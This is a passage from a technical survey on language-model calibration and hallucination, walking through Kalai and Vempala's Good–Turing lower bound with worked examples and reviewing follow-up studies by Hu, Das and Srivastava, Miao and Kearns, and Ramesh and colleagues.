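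The training used 24 families of distributions, and the main test used 12 others. For each test prompt, Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers and measured how far, on average, the values would have to move to match the requested distribution. They then took the median over families because one extreme answer can distort an average. Before training, for example, one model answered a request for a number that should average 1 with a number of about 10³¹. Both methods cut the typical error by a factor of two to four, and they performed about equally well with the same number of training steps. Samples and cross-entropy were therefore enough to teach the frequencies, as we would expect from the rescaling argument.

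The training also affected answers to requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city. When Gemma-3-27B answered each such request 100 times, 5.8 percent of its answers were distinct before training and 40.1 percent were distinct after soft-target training. The share of distinct answers rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models. On a benchmark that rewards both variety and quality, however, GPT-OSS-20B scored lower after training even though it gave more distinct answers. Most models also did worse on a set of general tests, most clearly in school maths. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to reason at length.

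Baldelli and colleagues make clear that their work concerns frequency, not correctness. It also differs from Kalai and Vempala's definition, because the target is a distribution the user requests rather than p, and the test compares the whole distribution rather than averages over groups. The results show that post-trained models can learn to match specified frequencies, but not that they become any better at judging whether their answers are right.

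### Many failures under one heading

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that many failures of language models are forms of miscalibration, and that calibration should become a main goal of training and testing. They distinguished four types. The last column of the table matches each type to frequency or correctness.

| Type | Example of a failure | What the model should match | Property |
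|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Choosing 7 more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 | The distribution in the request | Frequency |
| Semantic | Stating confidently that "strawberry" contains two Rs | How often such claims are correct | Correctness |
| Distributional | Giving the same few clichés in story after story | A reference distribution, such as the range of human answers | Frequency |
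| Metacognitive | Spending nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 | The model's actual chance of success, or the value of an action | Correctness, applied to the model's own abilities |

Kalai and Vempala's definition is closest to the distributional type, with ordinary text as the reference. But it covers false statements as well as valid ones, and it requires the model's probabilities to match those of the reference only on average within groups of similar predictions.

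One of the failures that Hu and colleagues describe is that a model can state a probability correctly but not produce outcomes at that rate. If a prompt says that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the model can repeat this figure when asked, but when it simulates tosses, the share of heads doesn't match.

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that these are separate problems with separate causes. They accept that no single remedy will fix all four, and present their framework as a way to diagnose failures rather than explain their causes. They argue that all four involve a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty, which separate fixes don't correct. For example, a higher temperature makes outputs more varied, but it doesn't help the model distinguish questions with many good answers from those with only one.

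To argue against the view that better models will be better calibrated anyway, they cite Cao, Valiant and Liang, who found that larger models accumulate errors in long texts at about the same rate as smaller ones. That finding concerns entropy calibration, so it is only weak, indirect evidence about whether confident answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues provide more relevant evidence about correctness. They found no relationship between the accuracy of base models and their calibration on short answers. But those base models were already mostly well calibrated, so there was little miscalibration for better models to reduce.

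Hu and colleagues also argue that even if users want only the single best answer, developers need reliable confidence to decide when to show one answer, search for more information or ask a person. This is a good argument for correctness calibration, but it does not require the model's answers to vary. If two possible answers to a factual question have 70 and 30 percent chances of being correct, the model should always give the first and report 70 percent confidence. When asked to simulate a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, it should answer heads in 70 percent of its responses. A benchmark that scored both tasks by output frequency would wrongly penalise the model for always giving the more likely answer to the factual question.

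## What calibration implies about false statements

Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that a model calibrated by frequency must give statements absent from its training data at least about as much probability as they have in real text. If the training data don't indicate which of these statements are true, almost all of the ones the model generates will be false.

### The bound

The simplest version of the bound holds for any method of training a model on n documents. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

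hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

Here R is the largest possible number of true statements per false one, and γ is the allowed probability that the inequality fails. This probability is taken over the random draw of which statements are true and which documents are in the training data.

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, the miscalibration is 0.05, and the model trained on a million documents. There is one true statement for every million false ones, and we want 99 percent confidence, so γ is 0.01. The third term is 3 × 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0003. The last is √(6 × ln 600/1,000,000), or about 0.0062. This gives

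0.2 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.14.

At least 14 percent of the model's output is therefore false, although its training data contain no falsehoods.

The last two terms are small here because there are many documents and many false statements. With only a thousand documents, the last term would be 0.196 and the bound would fall below zero. The bound would also fall below zero if there were only a thousand false statements for each true one, because the third term would be 0.3.

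The miscalibration can be measured with any grouping that depends only on the model and its training data, including the unbinned version and any number of adaptive bins. The bound still holds with an unsuitable grouping, but it is weaker. For the generative calibration error, we also have to subtract the bin width ε.

### Estimating what the training data lack

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, so the bound uses the monofact rate, which is the Good–Turing estimate of it. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) notes that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

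To see why it works, we can remove one document from the training data and check whether its fact appears in any of the other n − 1. If it doesn't, the fact is new compared with the rest, which happens exactly when it was a monofact. If we repeat this for every document, the share of documents whose fact is new is therefore the monofact rate. For example, if ten documents report one fact five times, another three times and two more once each, the monofact rate is 2/10.

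The algebra is also short. A statement with frequency p(y) is absent from all n documents with probability (1 − p(y))ⁿ, and appears exactly once with probability n·p(y)·(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹. On average, then,

missing mass = the sum of p(y)·(1 − p(y))ⁿ,

monofact rate = the sum of p(y)·(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹.

The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p(y), and the monofact rate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n on average. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, credit Good with showing that the estimate is nearly unbiased, and add a confidence interval for the missing mass.

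*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error for the worst-case distribution is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With a million documents, the typical error is then about 0.0008. No other method can guarantee a typical error below about 0.0005. The corresponding term in the bound, 0.0062, is larger because it must also cover unusually large errors.

All this assumes the documents are independent draws from the same source. If every document appeared twice, no fact would appear exactly once and the monofact rate would be zero, but the missing mass would not change. Developers remove many duplicates from training data, as Kalai and Vempala mention when considering whether a large collection would contain many monofacts. They also point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

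The rate of false statements depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch report something found nowhere else. A calibrated model would then be wrong in about half of its statements about lunches. By contrast, even a research paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. In a 2024 talk, *When calibration goes awry*, Kalai noted that the Good–Turing estimate is small for paper references even though they are a notorious source of hallucinations. The bound therefore does not explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent them because they have too little capacity to store so many facts.

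### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact. They expect that this assumption could be relaxed with more notation, but acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case the bound would not apply.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no falsehoods. They expect even higher error rates from realistic data, since models can repeat the errors in them.

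For the bound to be useful, false statements must also far outnumber true ones. If a town has 1,000 restaurants that serve the same 100 dishes, then for each meal someone ate there, 99,999 other combinations of restaurant and dish are false. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so at 99 percent confidence the bound's third term is 0.82, which makes the bound useless for birthdays.

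The most important assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, is that given the training data, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in real text. The training data therefore don't indicate which unseen statements are true. For example, regularity holds if the true statements are chosen at random and put in random order, and each one's frequency depends only on its place in that order.

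Real facts usually have more of a pattern than this. A model can predict the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day, and it can learn the rules of arithmetic and write correct sums that nobody has written before. The regularity assumption fits arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as the year *The Shining* came out, an example from Uzunoglu and colleagues. The bound does not explain errors in arithmetic. It also doesn't explain errors in summaries of a document given to the model, since a summary can be checked against the document.

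A weaker condition allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average one, and multiplies the third term by r. Suppose each person eats one lunch a day. Once the training data report a lunch, every other claim about that meal must be false, so the unseen statements are no longer equally likely. If the data cover four fifths of all meals, r is about 5, and the third term in our example rises only from 0.0003 to 0.0015. But dropping the assumption of equal expected frequencies, and keeping only equal chances of being true, multiplies Kalai and Vempala's version of the term by n. In our example the term is then 300, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

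### The proof

Let q be the coarsening of p over the model's groups. The proof starts with the missing mass, the probability of unseen statements under p. It then shows how much of this probability remains under q and under g, and how much of what remains under g goes to false statements.

The step from p to q involves averaging within groups. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, averaging can move probability from the unseen ones to the seen ones. But each seen statement gains at most the average frequency of the group's unseen statements. The total moved is therefore, on average, at most

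number of seen statements × expected frequency of one unseen statement.

Suppose the million documents in our example contain 300,000 different facts and the missing mass is 0.2. With a million falsehoods per truth, there are at least 300 billion unseen statements, so their average frequency is at most 0.2 divided by 300 billion. Multiplying this bound by 300,000 gives 0.0000002, so averaging leaves almost all of the 0.2 on unseen statements.

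This is why matching by groups is enough for the theorem. A calibrated model can give every statement the wrong probability, but those errors can't shift probability away from unseen statements as a whole unless its groups combine true unseen statements with many seen ones. For example, a group of nine seen statements with frequency 0.001 each and one unseen statement with frequency 0.011 has an average of 0.002, so averaging lowers the unseen statement's probability by 0.009. To do this on a large scale, the training method would have to pick out the few true statements from the billions of unseen ones, and regularity rules that out.

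The next step is from q to g. The miscalibration is the total variation distance between them, so they cannot differ by more than this on the unseen statements as a whole:

g(unseen) ≥ q(unseen) − miscalibration.

In the example, the model must give at least about 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 to unseen statements.

Nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. Each unseen statement has the same chance of being true, at most one in a million, whether the model gives it a high or a low probability. On average, then, at most a millionth of the model's output consists of true unseen statements.

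The losses from averaging and from true unseen statements add up to at most 2R on average. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to turn this into a bound that holds with high probability. Under this inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. They use two thirds of γ for this step, so k is 150 in our example, and the losses exceed 150 × 2R = 0.0003 with probability at most 1/150. The remaining third covers the error of the Good–Turing estimate.

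### One model that invents and one that repeats

Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that shows the bound cannot be much higher. The model spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over unseen statements, and the rest evenly over seen ones. All its false statements are unseen, so its hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate. In our example of a million documents, its hallucination rate is just under 0.2. Its miscalibration is at most about 0.007, so by the bound, that rate must be at least 0.186.

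A repeating model copies a randomly chosen training document each time. It never makes a false statement, because the training data contain none, but it gives every unseen statement zero probability. These statements form a group whose total probability is zero under the model's distribution g and equals the missing mass under the true distribution p, so the model's miscalibration is at least the missing mass.

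For example, ten training documents report fact A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. In real text, these facts have frequencies of 0.45, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.04. There are also a million unseen statements, 20 of which are true, each with a frequency of 0.01. The monofact rate and the missing mass are both 0.2. The spreading model gives 0.2 to each of the four seen facts and 0.0000002 to each unseen statement. The repeating model gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the seen facts.

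| Model | Miscalibration | Distance from p | Cross-entropy (bits) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | 0 | 0.5 | 6.31 | 20% |
| Repeating | 0.2 | 0.2 | infinite | 0% |
| g = p | 0 | 0 | 2.78 | 0% |

The spreading model is perfectly calibrated but further from p than the repeating model. The repeating model has infinite cross-entropy because it gives zero probability to 20 facts that occur in real text.

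The perfect model in the last row is calibrated and never wrong, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem limits what a model can learn from the data and does not show that every calibrated distribution contains falsehoods. To produce the perfect model from these ten documents, a training method would have to pick the 20 true statements out of a million with no information about which ones are true. The theorem allows for this kind of luck in the small probability γ.

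A model can have low cross-entropy and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary language model. Less than 1 percent of its output is false, and its cross-entropy exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document, which is very little for a long document. They leave open whether a hallucination rate can be derived from predictive accuracy alone.

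### Prompts and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem does not account for prompts, though people usually give a chatbot one. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts can make hallucination more or less likely. If a prompt asks for the names of the 15 elves of San Salami, for example, the model cannot truthfully give them. But if the prompt already contains all the facts, the model does not need to add any.

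In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to prompts and allowed "I don't know" as a valid response. They compare generating answers with the task of classifying them. Half of the classifier's test cases are real prompts with valid responses, and the other half pair prompts with randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we accept a response when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. They prove that

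error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and δ is the calibration gap at that one threshold.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistakes separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error counts for at most half of 1/|E| in the classification test. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classification error. The valid responses that the classifier rejects are all below the 1/|E| threshold, where the model's total probability matches that of real text to within δ. Valid responses below the threshold receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest of the probability there goes to errors.

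A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". Suppose a model always answers 80 percent of such questions correctly, and the training data contain no information about the other 20 percent. In real text, the response is always the correct date. The table compares three ways to handle the unknown birthdays.

| Response to unknown birthdays | Classification error | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
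|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each date with probability 1/365 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| One guessed date, always the same | 0.1 | 0.199 | below 0 | 0.199 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0 |

The model that spreads its guesses is calibrated at the threshold, and its error rate is almost exactly equal to the bound. The other two are about equally miscalibrated, but one is wrong about nearly every unknown birthday and the other is never wrong. Miscalibration therefore allows a model to avoid errors but does not guarantee that it will.

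For arbitrary facts, the classification error leads back to the Good–Turing estimate. The answers to questions absent from the training data are independent of everything the model has learned, so we can imagine choosing them at random after training. On these questions, any classifier based on the model has an expected error of one half. Twice that, multiplied by the share of such questions, gives the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". With 99 percent confidence,

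error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only 0.0055, compared with 0.82 for the corresponding term in the 2024 bound. But the term for sampling error is much larger than before, at 0.118 for a million examples. With a billion examples it falls to 0.005.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this bound. It memorises the answers in the training data. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so this bound too cannot be raised much when there are enough examples.

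The classification argument also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Suppose a prompt asks a model to decrypt a secret message. A correct answer exists, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient method can tell it from a wrong one much better than chance. A calibrated model must then usually give wrong answers unless it says "I don't know" as often as real text does. In Kalai and colleagues' example, real text always gives the decrypted message, so a calibrated model almost always errs.

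If there is exactly one valid answer and "I don't know" is not allowed, the calibration term disappears altogether. Suppose each question has at least C possible answers, and consider classifiers that accept an answer when a model's probability for it is above some threshold. If every such classifier, for every model of a given type, has a classification error of at least m, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × m.

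For the trigram model that must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and m is one half, so the bound gives the error rate of one half calculated earlier. This result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, because a model that must answer and cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will make mistakes.

*Nature* published a later version of this work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). These results do not show that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. Kalai and colleagues reject that claim in a summary for OpenAI because models can abstain when uncertain. Their 2025 paper gives the example of a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, answers "I don't know" to everything else, and does not need to be calibrated.

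### Any probability on unseen statements is enough

In May 2026, Das and Srivastava asked which property of a calibrated model actually makes it hallucinate. Their answer is what they call innovation, which means giving any probability to statements absent from the training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but they don't need equal expected frequencies. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. They prove that if g(unseen) is above zero, then

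the probability that the hallucination rate is above zero ≥ 1 − K/|U|.

The proof needs only one unseen statement to which the model gives some probability. Each of the |U| unseen statements has the same chance of being true, and at most K of them are true, so that chance is at most K/|U|. With a million falsehoods per truth, the chosen statement has at least a 999,999 in a million chance of being false. Conversely, any false statement a model makes must be unseen, because the training data in this setting contain only true statements.

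Taken alone, this result is of limited practical use. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that a model which gives every string some probability will obviously produce some falsehoods, and that the important question is how many. Das and Srivastava therefore also prove bounds on the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ, for any γ between K/|U| and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ g(unseen) × (1 − K/(γ|U|)).

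If there is one true statement for every million false ones, then with 99 percent confidence, at least 99.99 percent of the unseen statements a model generates are false. This bound does not depend on how miscalibrated the model is, and it does not weaken as the training data grow.

For even higher confidence, they argue that a model must "scatter or spike". Suppose at most nine unseen statements are true, out of nine million, and a model gives the nine million a total probability of 0.2. Divide this total by K + 1 = 10 to get 0.02. If the model scatters its probability so that no unseen statement gets more than 0.02, the nine true ones get at most 0.18 between them, leaving at least 0.02 for false ones. If some unseen statement does get more than 0.02, that spike is false with probability of at least 999,999 in a million. Either way, the hallucination rate is at least 0.02 with at least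 this probability. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ g(unseen)/(K + 1)

with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. The guarantee is very weak if there are many facts. For K equal to a million, it covers only about a millionth of the probability on unseen statements. Its advantage is that it still holds at confidence levels where the other bounds are empty.

### A test on customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested the connection on 2,350 different customer reviews of at most 20 words each. They trained six n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1 words, with n from 2 to 7. For each model, they measured the share of generated texts that were not in the training data. They and four language models then judged whether generated texts were reviews, with the researchers labelling about 900 texts by hand. A text that did not pass as a review counted as a hallucination.

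For every judge, the hallucination rate closely tracked the share of new texts. The same was true when Das and Srivastava counted a text as new only if its meaning, as measured by another model, differed enough from that of every training review. This suggests a developer might estimate a model's hallucination rate by checking how much of its output is new.

But the judges considered only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so a fluent complaint about a meal that nobody ate would pass. The six models also differ mainly in how many words of context they use. With more context, an n-gram model copies longer stretches of its training data, so its output becomes both less original and more coherent. The two rates would therefore fall together even if newness had no connection with factual errors. Das and Srivastava also tried n-gram models on invented biographies, where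 the two rates were exactly equal, but they acknowledge that one would expect this from data with so little structure. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### What calibration still explains

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, every false statement is unseen, so we can write

hallucination rate = share of output that is unseen × share of that output that is false.

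Das and Srivastava's results concern the share of a model's unseen statements that are false. If the unseen facts are arbitrary, this share is close to 1 for any model, calibrated or not. Calibration helps determine how much probability the model puts on unseen statements, because a calibrated model must give them a total probability close to the missing mass or higher. A model that puts a billionth of its probability on unseen statements will almost surely have a nonzero hallucination rate, but its false statements will probably be too rare for anyone to notice.

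Das and Srivastava also derive a link between missing mass and unseen output from weaker assumptions:

g(unseen) ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − miscalibration.

This bound holds even if someone who knows p chooses the groups, but dividing by K + 1 makes it very weak. With 300,000 true statements and a missing mass of 0.2, the first term is less than one in a million, so even a tiny miscalibration makes the bound trivial. To get a bound with the full missing mass, we need Kalai and Vempala's assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies.

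Calibration sets only a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates. Das and Srivastava summarise the earlier theorem as showing that a calibrated model hallucinates at approximately the rate of the missing mass, but the uniform distribution is a counterexample. It is calibrated, yet if there are a million false statements for every true one, almost everything it generates is false, however small the missing mass.

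The limit does imply that, with a monofact rate of 0.2 and the other numbers from our example, a model that makes false statements only 2 percent of the time must have a miscalibration of at least about 0.17. More training data can lower this minimum by reducing the missing mass. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on whether outputs are true can also help, because a model could then generate new statements without having to guess which are true. They suggest treating a model with a search tool as a single system whose seen statements include everything it can retrieve. Such a system may still hallucinate if it generates statements found in neither its training data nor the documents it can search.

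## Measuring miscalibration on film facts and invented biographies

Computing miscalibration exactly requires knowing p, which is unknown for text from the internet. Researchers who make their own training data know p because they decide how common each statement is. Miao and Kearns did this with film facts and with invented biographies, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. They varied the monofact rate and the miscalibration, the two main terms in Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination, and measured how often the models made false statements.

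### Film facts and word pairs

The first setting uses 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact lists an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, in that order. Miao and Kearns made a random number of copies of each fact, usually drawn from a Pareto distribution, where the chance of getting more than x times the minimum is 1/x^γ. With γ = 1, one fact in ten has more than ten times the minimum number of copies, but with γ = 3 only one in a thousand does. Raising γ therefore spreads the copies more evenly across the facts.

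A fact's p is its number of copies divided by the total. Miao and Kearns drew 5,000 training examples at random from the copies. With a low γ, the same films come up repeatedly, so the monofact rate is low, while with a high γ most films in the training data appear only once. They also tried bell-shaped and Poisson distributions, but these gave a much narrower range of monofact rates.

The model is a bigram model, which generates each entry based only on the one before it. Every fact has a single wording, so g is the probability of the first entry times the probabilities of the five steps that follow. The model generates 5,000 statements, and any that are not among the 20,000 facts count as hallucinations.

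Miao and Kearns measured miscalibration with log-width bins (ε = 0.1), and adaptive bins gave comparable results. Their formulas equate the averaged score with the generative calibration error, though the two can differ by up to 0.1 with the log-width bins.

As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50 percent. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite this as evidence that novelty in the training data drives hallucination as the theory predicts, but the theory predicts only a minimum hallucination rate. For 5,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the bound's sampling term is about 0.09. With a monofact rate near 1 and a hallucination rate of 0.5, the miscalibration must therefore be at least about 0.4. Miao and Kearns did find more miscalibration at higher monofact rates, even before they tried to cause any. This is probably because an entry that occurs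 once has only one possible successor, so the model often copies whole training examples.

Changing γ also changes more than the monofact rate. These models make false statements mainly by starting with one film and finishing with another, which can happen wherever two films share an entry. Training data with fewer different films have fewer places where this can happen.

### Repeating some of the facts

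Miao and Kearns then changed the miscalibration without changing the monofact rate, which they calculated from the original 5,000 examples. They picked some of the training examples and increased the model's counts for each one's first entry and each of its pairs. The extra counts are not new draws from p, so the missing mass stays the same.

A case with only two films shows why this can help. Suppose they are equally common in real text, appear once each in the training data, and share a director but nothing else. After the director's name, the model produces either ending with equal probability, so it generates each of the two correct statements and each of the two mixtures 25 percent of the time. All four statements have the same g and an average p of 0.25, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but half of its output is false.

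Now add ten copies of the first film. The model starts with that film 11 times in 12, and after the director's name it chooses that film's ending 11 times in 12. The mixtures now make up

2 × 11/12 × 1/12 ≈ 0.15

of its output, so the hallucination rate falls from 50 to 15 percent. The miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.49, mostly because the model has almost stopped mentioning the second film. If we add ten copies of the second film too, all the fractions return to their old values, and so do the hallucination rate and the miscalibration.

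The experiment followed the same pattern. Giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 examples, about 6 percent, halved the hallucination rate in some runs and substantially increased miscalibration. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. As the number of reweighted examples approached 5,000, miscalibration returned to its original level.

### Biographies in T5 and GPT-2

For the second setting, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, in sentences built from randomly chosen templates. They fine-tuned four existing models on these biographies: T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, all with fewer than a billion parameters. T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, while GPT-2 does both with a single network, as most chatbots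 do.

They again used Pareto distributions to vary how often biographies were repeated, and the monofact rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Low rates led to faster learning and fewer hallucinations. The highest rates are difficult to relate to the theory, because 10,000 independent draws from 10,000 biographies have an expected monofact rate of at most about 37 percent. A training set of that size with a rate of 99.8 percent cannot plausibly come from such draws. It would contain almost every biography once, so the missing mass would be close to zero and the monofact rate would no longer estimate it.

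The main test of repetition used a monofact rate of 27.65 percent. For the last third of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times, so these made up about a third of the examples in that phase. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent, while its miscalibration rose and stayed high.

Miao and Kearns also prompted the model for single facts, such as a person's birthday, and measured how often it was wrong. This error rate dipped slightly after the repetition began and then returned to about its earlier level, so they conclude that the method does not harm accuracy. With ordinary training, however, the error rate would have kept falling slowly. The method therefore reduces false statements in free writing, but leaves the model somewhat less accurate at recalling facts on request than ordinary training would.

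The timing mattered, and it mattered differently for the two kinds of model:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8 to 10 percent less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated data differently, and advise choosing the timing to suit the design. This explanation is tentative because there are only two models of each design, and they also differ in their original training.

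Across several settings, they found that repeating 15 percent of the examples five times late in training reduced hallucination most relative to the added computation. The largest reduction in hallucination was 62 percent, which took 2.5 times the usual computation. They chose the examples at random. They expect, but have not tested, that repeating only monofacts would work better, because the model may already know the more common facts well.

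### A bound without the true distribution

Developers do not know p, so Miao and Kearns also derived a version of the bound that needs only the model and its training data. It replaces miscalibration with a KL divergence that compares the training data with the model's output bin by bin. After they repeated some training examples, this divergence and the miscalibration both rose.

The replacement makes the bound weaker in two ways. One comes from converting a divergence into a distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, guarantees that

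total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

Suppose one group makes up 90 percent of the training examples and 80 percent of the model's output. The distance is 0.1, the divergence is 0.037 nats, and the inequality gives 0.136. Using the divergence instead of the distance therefore lowers the bound by another 0.036, even when the training data match real text exactly.

A bin's share of the training examples also usually differs by chance from its share of real text, so the bound needs an extra term for this error. For bins chosen in advance, the error shrinks as the training data grow. But these bins depend on g, which depends on the training data.

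The repeating model copies a random training example each time and is never wrong. It gives the training facts exactly their training frequencies, so the divergence is zero. If the missing mass is 0.2 and the added terms are small, the new bound implies that about 20 percent of the model's output is false, although none of it is. The original bound avoids this mistake because the model's miscalibration is at least 0.2. The new bound can hold for this model only if the added terms are about as large as the missing mass, which would make the bound uninformative.

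This kind of error is not unlikely either. The divergence from the training shares to the model's shares equals the most that rescaling whole groups could reduce the training loss. In the example with 90 and 80 percent, this is 0.037 nats, as in the earlier audit. Training reduces the divergence whether the model learns the general distribution or memorises the examples, so a low value is not evidence that the model is calibrated to p.

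### The direction of miscalibration

Miao and Kearns call their method "miscalibration injection" and conclude that some miscalibration appears necessary to reduce hallucination. The word "miscalibration" in that name is misleading, because miscalibration can also increase hallucination, depending on which outputs gain probability.

Suppose the missing mass is 0.2 and there are a million false statements for every true one. A model divides its output between seen and unseen statements, and gives equal probability to all the statements within each group. The miscalibration is then the difference between 0.2 and the share of its output that is unseen. Leaving out the small terms, the results are:

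| Share of output that is unseen | Miscalibration | Lower bound on hallucination | Actual hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0% | 40% |

The first and last models have the same miscalibration and the same lower bound, although one is never wrong and the other is wrong 40 percent of the time. Total variation distance adds up absolute differences, so it does not show whether a model generates unseen statements too rarely or too often. KL divergence has the same limitation because it is also never negative.

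The bound holds for all five models because it is only a minimum. Miao and Kearns treat it as an approximation to the actual rate, which works in the upper half of the table but fails in the lower half. The bound is also consistent with late repetition reducing hallucination in T5 and increasing it in GPT-2.

They attribute the reduction to "confidence redistribution", in which repetition moves probability into the bins with the highest g, so the model is less likely to sample from the uncertain remainder. Statistical tests confirmed that the distribution of miscalibration across the bins changed, except when the selected examples received no additional copies. Repetition helps when it moves probability from unseen statements to known facts. Concentration alone would not help, because a model that put half its probability on a single unseen statement would almost certainly be wrong half the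 time.

The n-gram models that Das and Srivastava trained on invented biographies fit this explanation. Even without any repetition, those that used three or more previous entries as context rarely produced anything new, so they rarely hallucinated.

A developer can estimate the direction of miscalibration by subtracting the monofact rate from the share of the model's output that is new. A negative result means the model generates new statements less often than people write them. This requires the monofact rate to be a good estimate of the missing mass. The developer must also be able to tell whether a statement is new, however it is worded.

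### Noise added for privacy

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) reports miscalibration in both directions. The study examined differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example barely changes the probability of any result. A number called the privacy budget limits this change, and a smaller budget requires more random noise.

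The first experiment was a repeat of Miao and Kearns's word-pair experiment, using invented facts each linking a person, a food and a place. With 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places, there were 25,000 possible statements, of which 2,000 were true. The model learned from 200 random draws and generated 3,000 statements. Repeating selected facts ten times reduced the hallucination rate modestly, but the rate did not fall steadily as more facts were repeated. Adding noise to the counts raised the rate, and more noise raised it further.

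There are 1,000 possible pairs of a person and a food, and 200 examples can contain at most 200 of them, so at least 800 pairs have a count of zero. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and Ramesh and colleagues set negative counts back to zero, so about half of the unseen pairs get a positive count. If the noise has a typical size of 1, the unseen pairs gain a total of about 400, twice the 200 real counts, and the model writes mostly about meals that nobody reported.

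The experiment illustrates the direction of miscalibration but does not test Kalai and Vempala's theorem. With only 11.5 false statements for each true one and 200 training examples, the theorem's bound is far below zero at 99 percent confidence.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles created after it was first trained. They had it write articles on some of the same topics, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

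| Version of GPT-J | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Privacy budget of 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Privacy budget of 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except on the AI articles at a privacy budget of 16. The gap was larger for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with a budget of 2. It scored 39.5 percent on science, compared with 50.4 percent for a Gemma 3 model of the same size.

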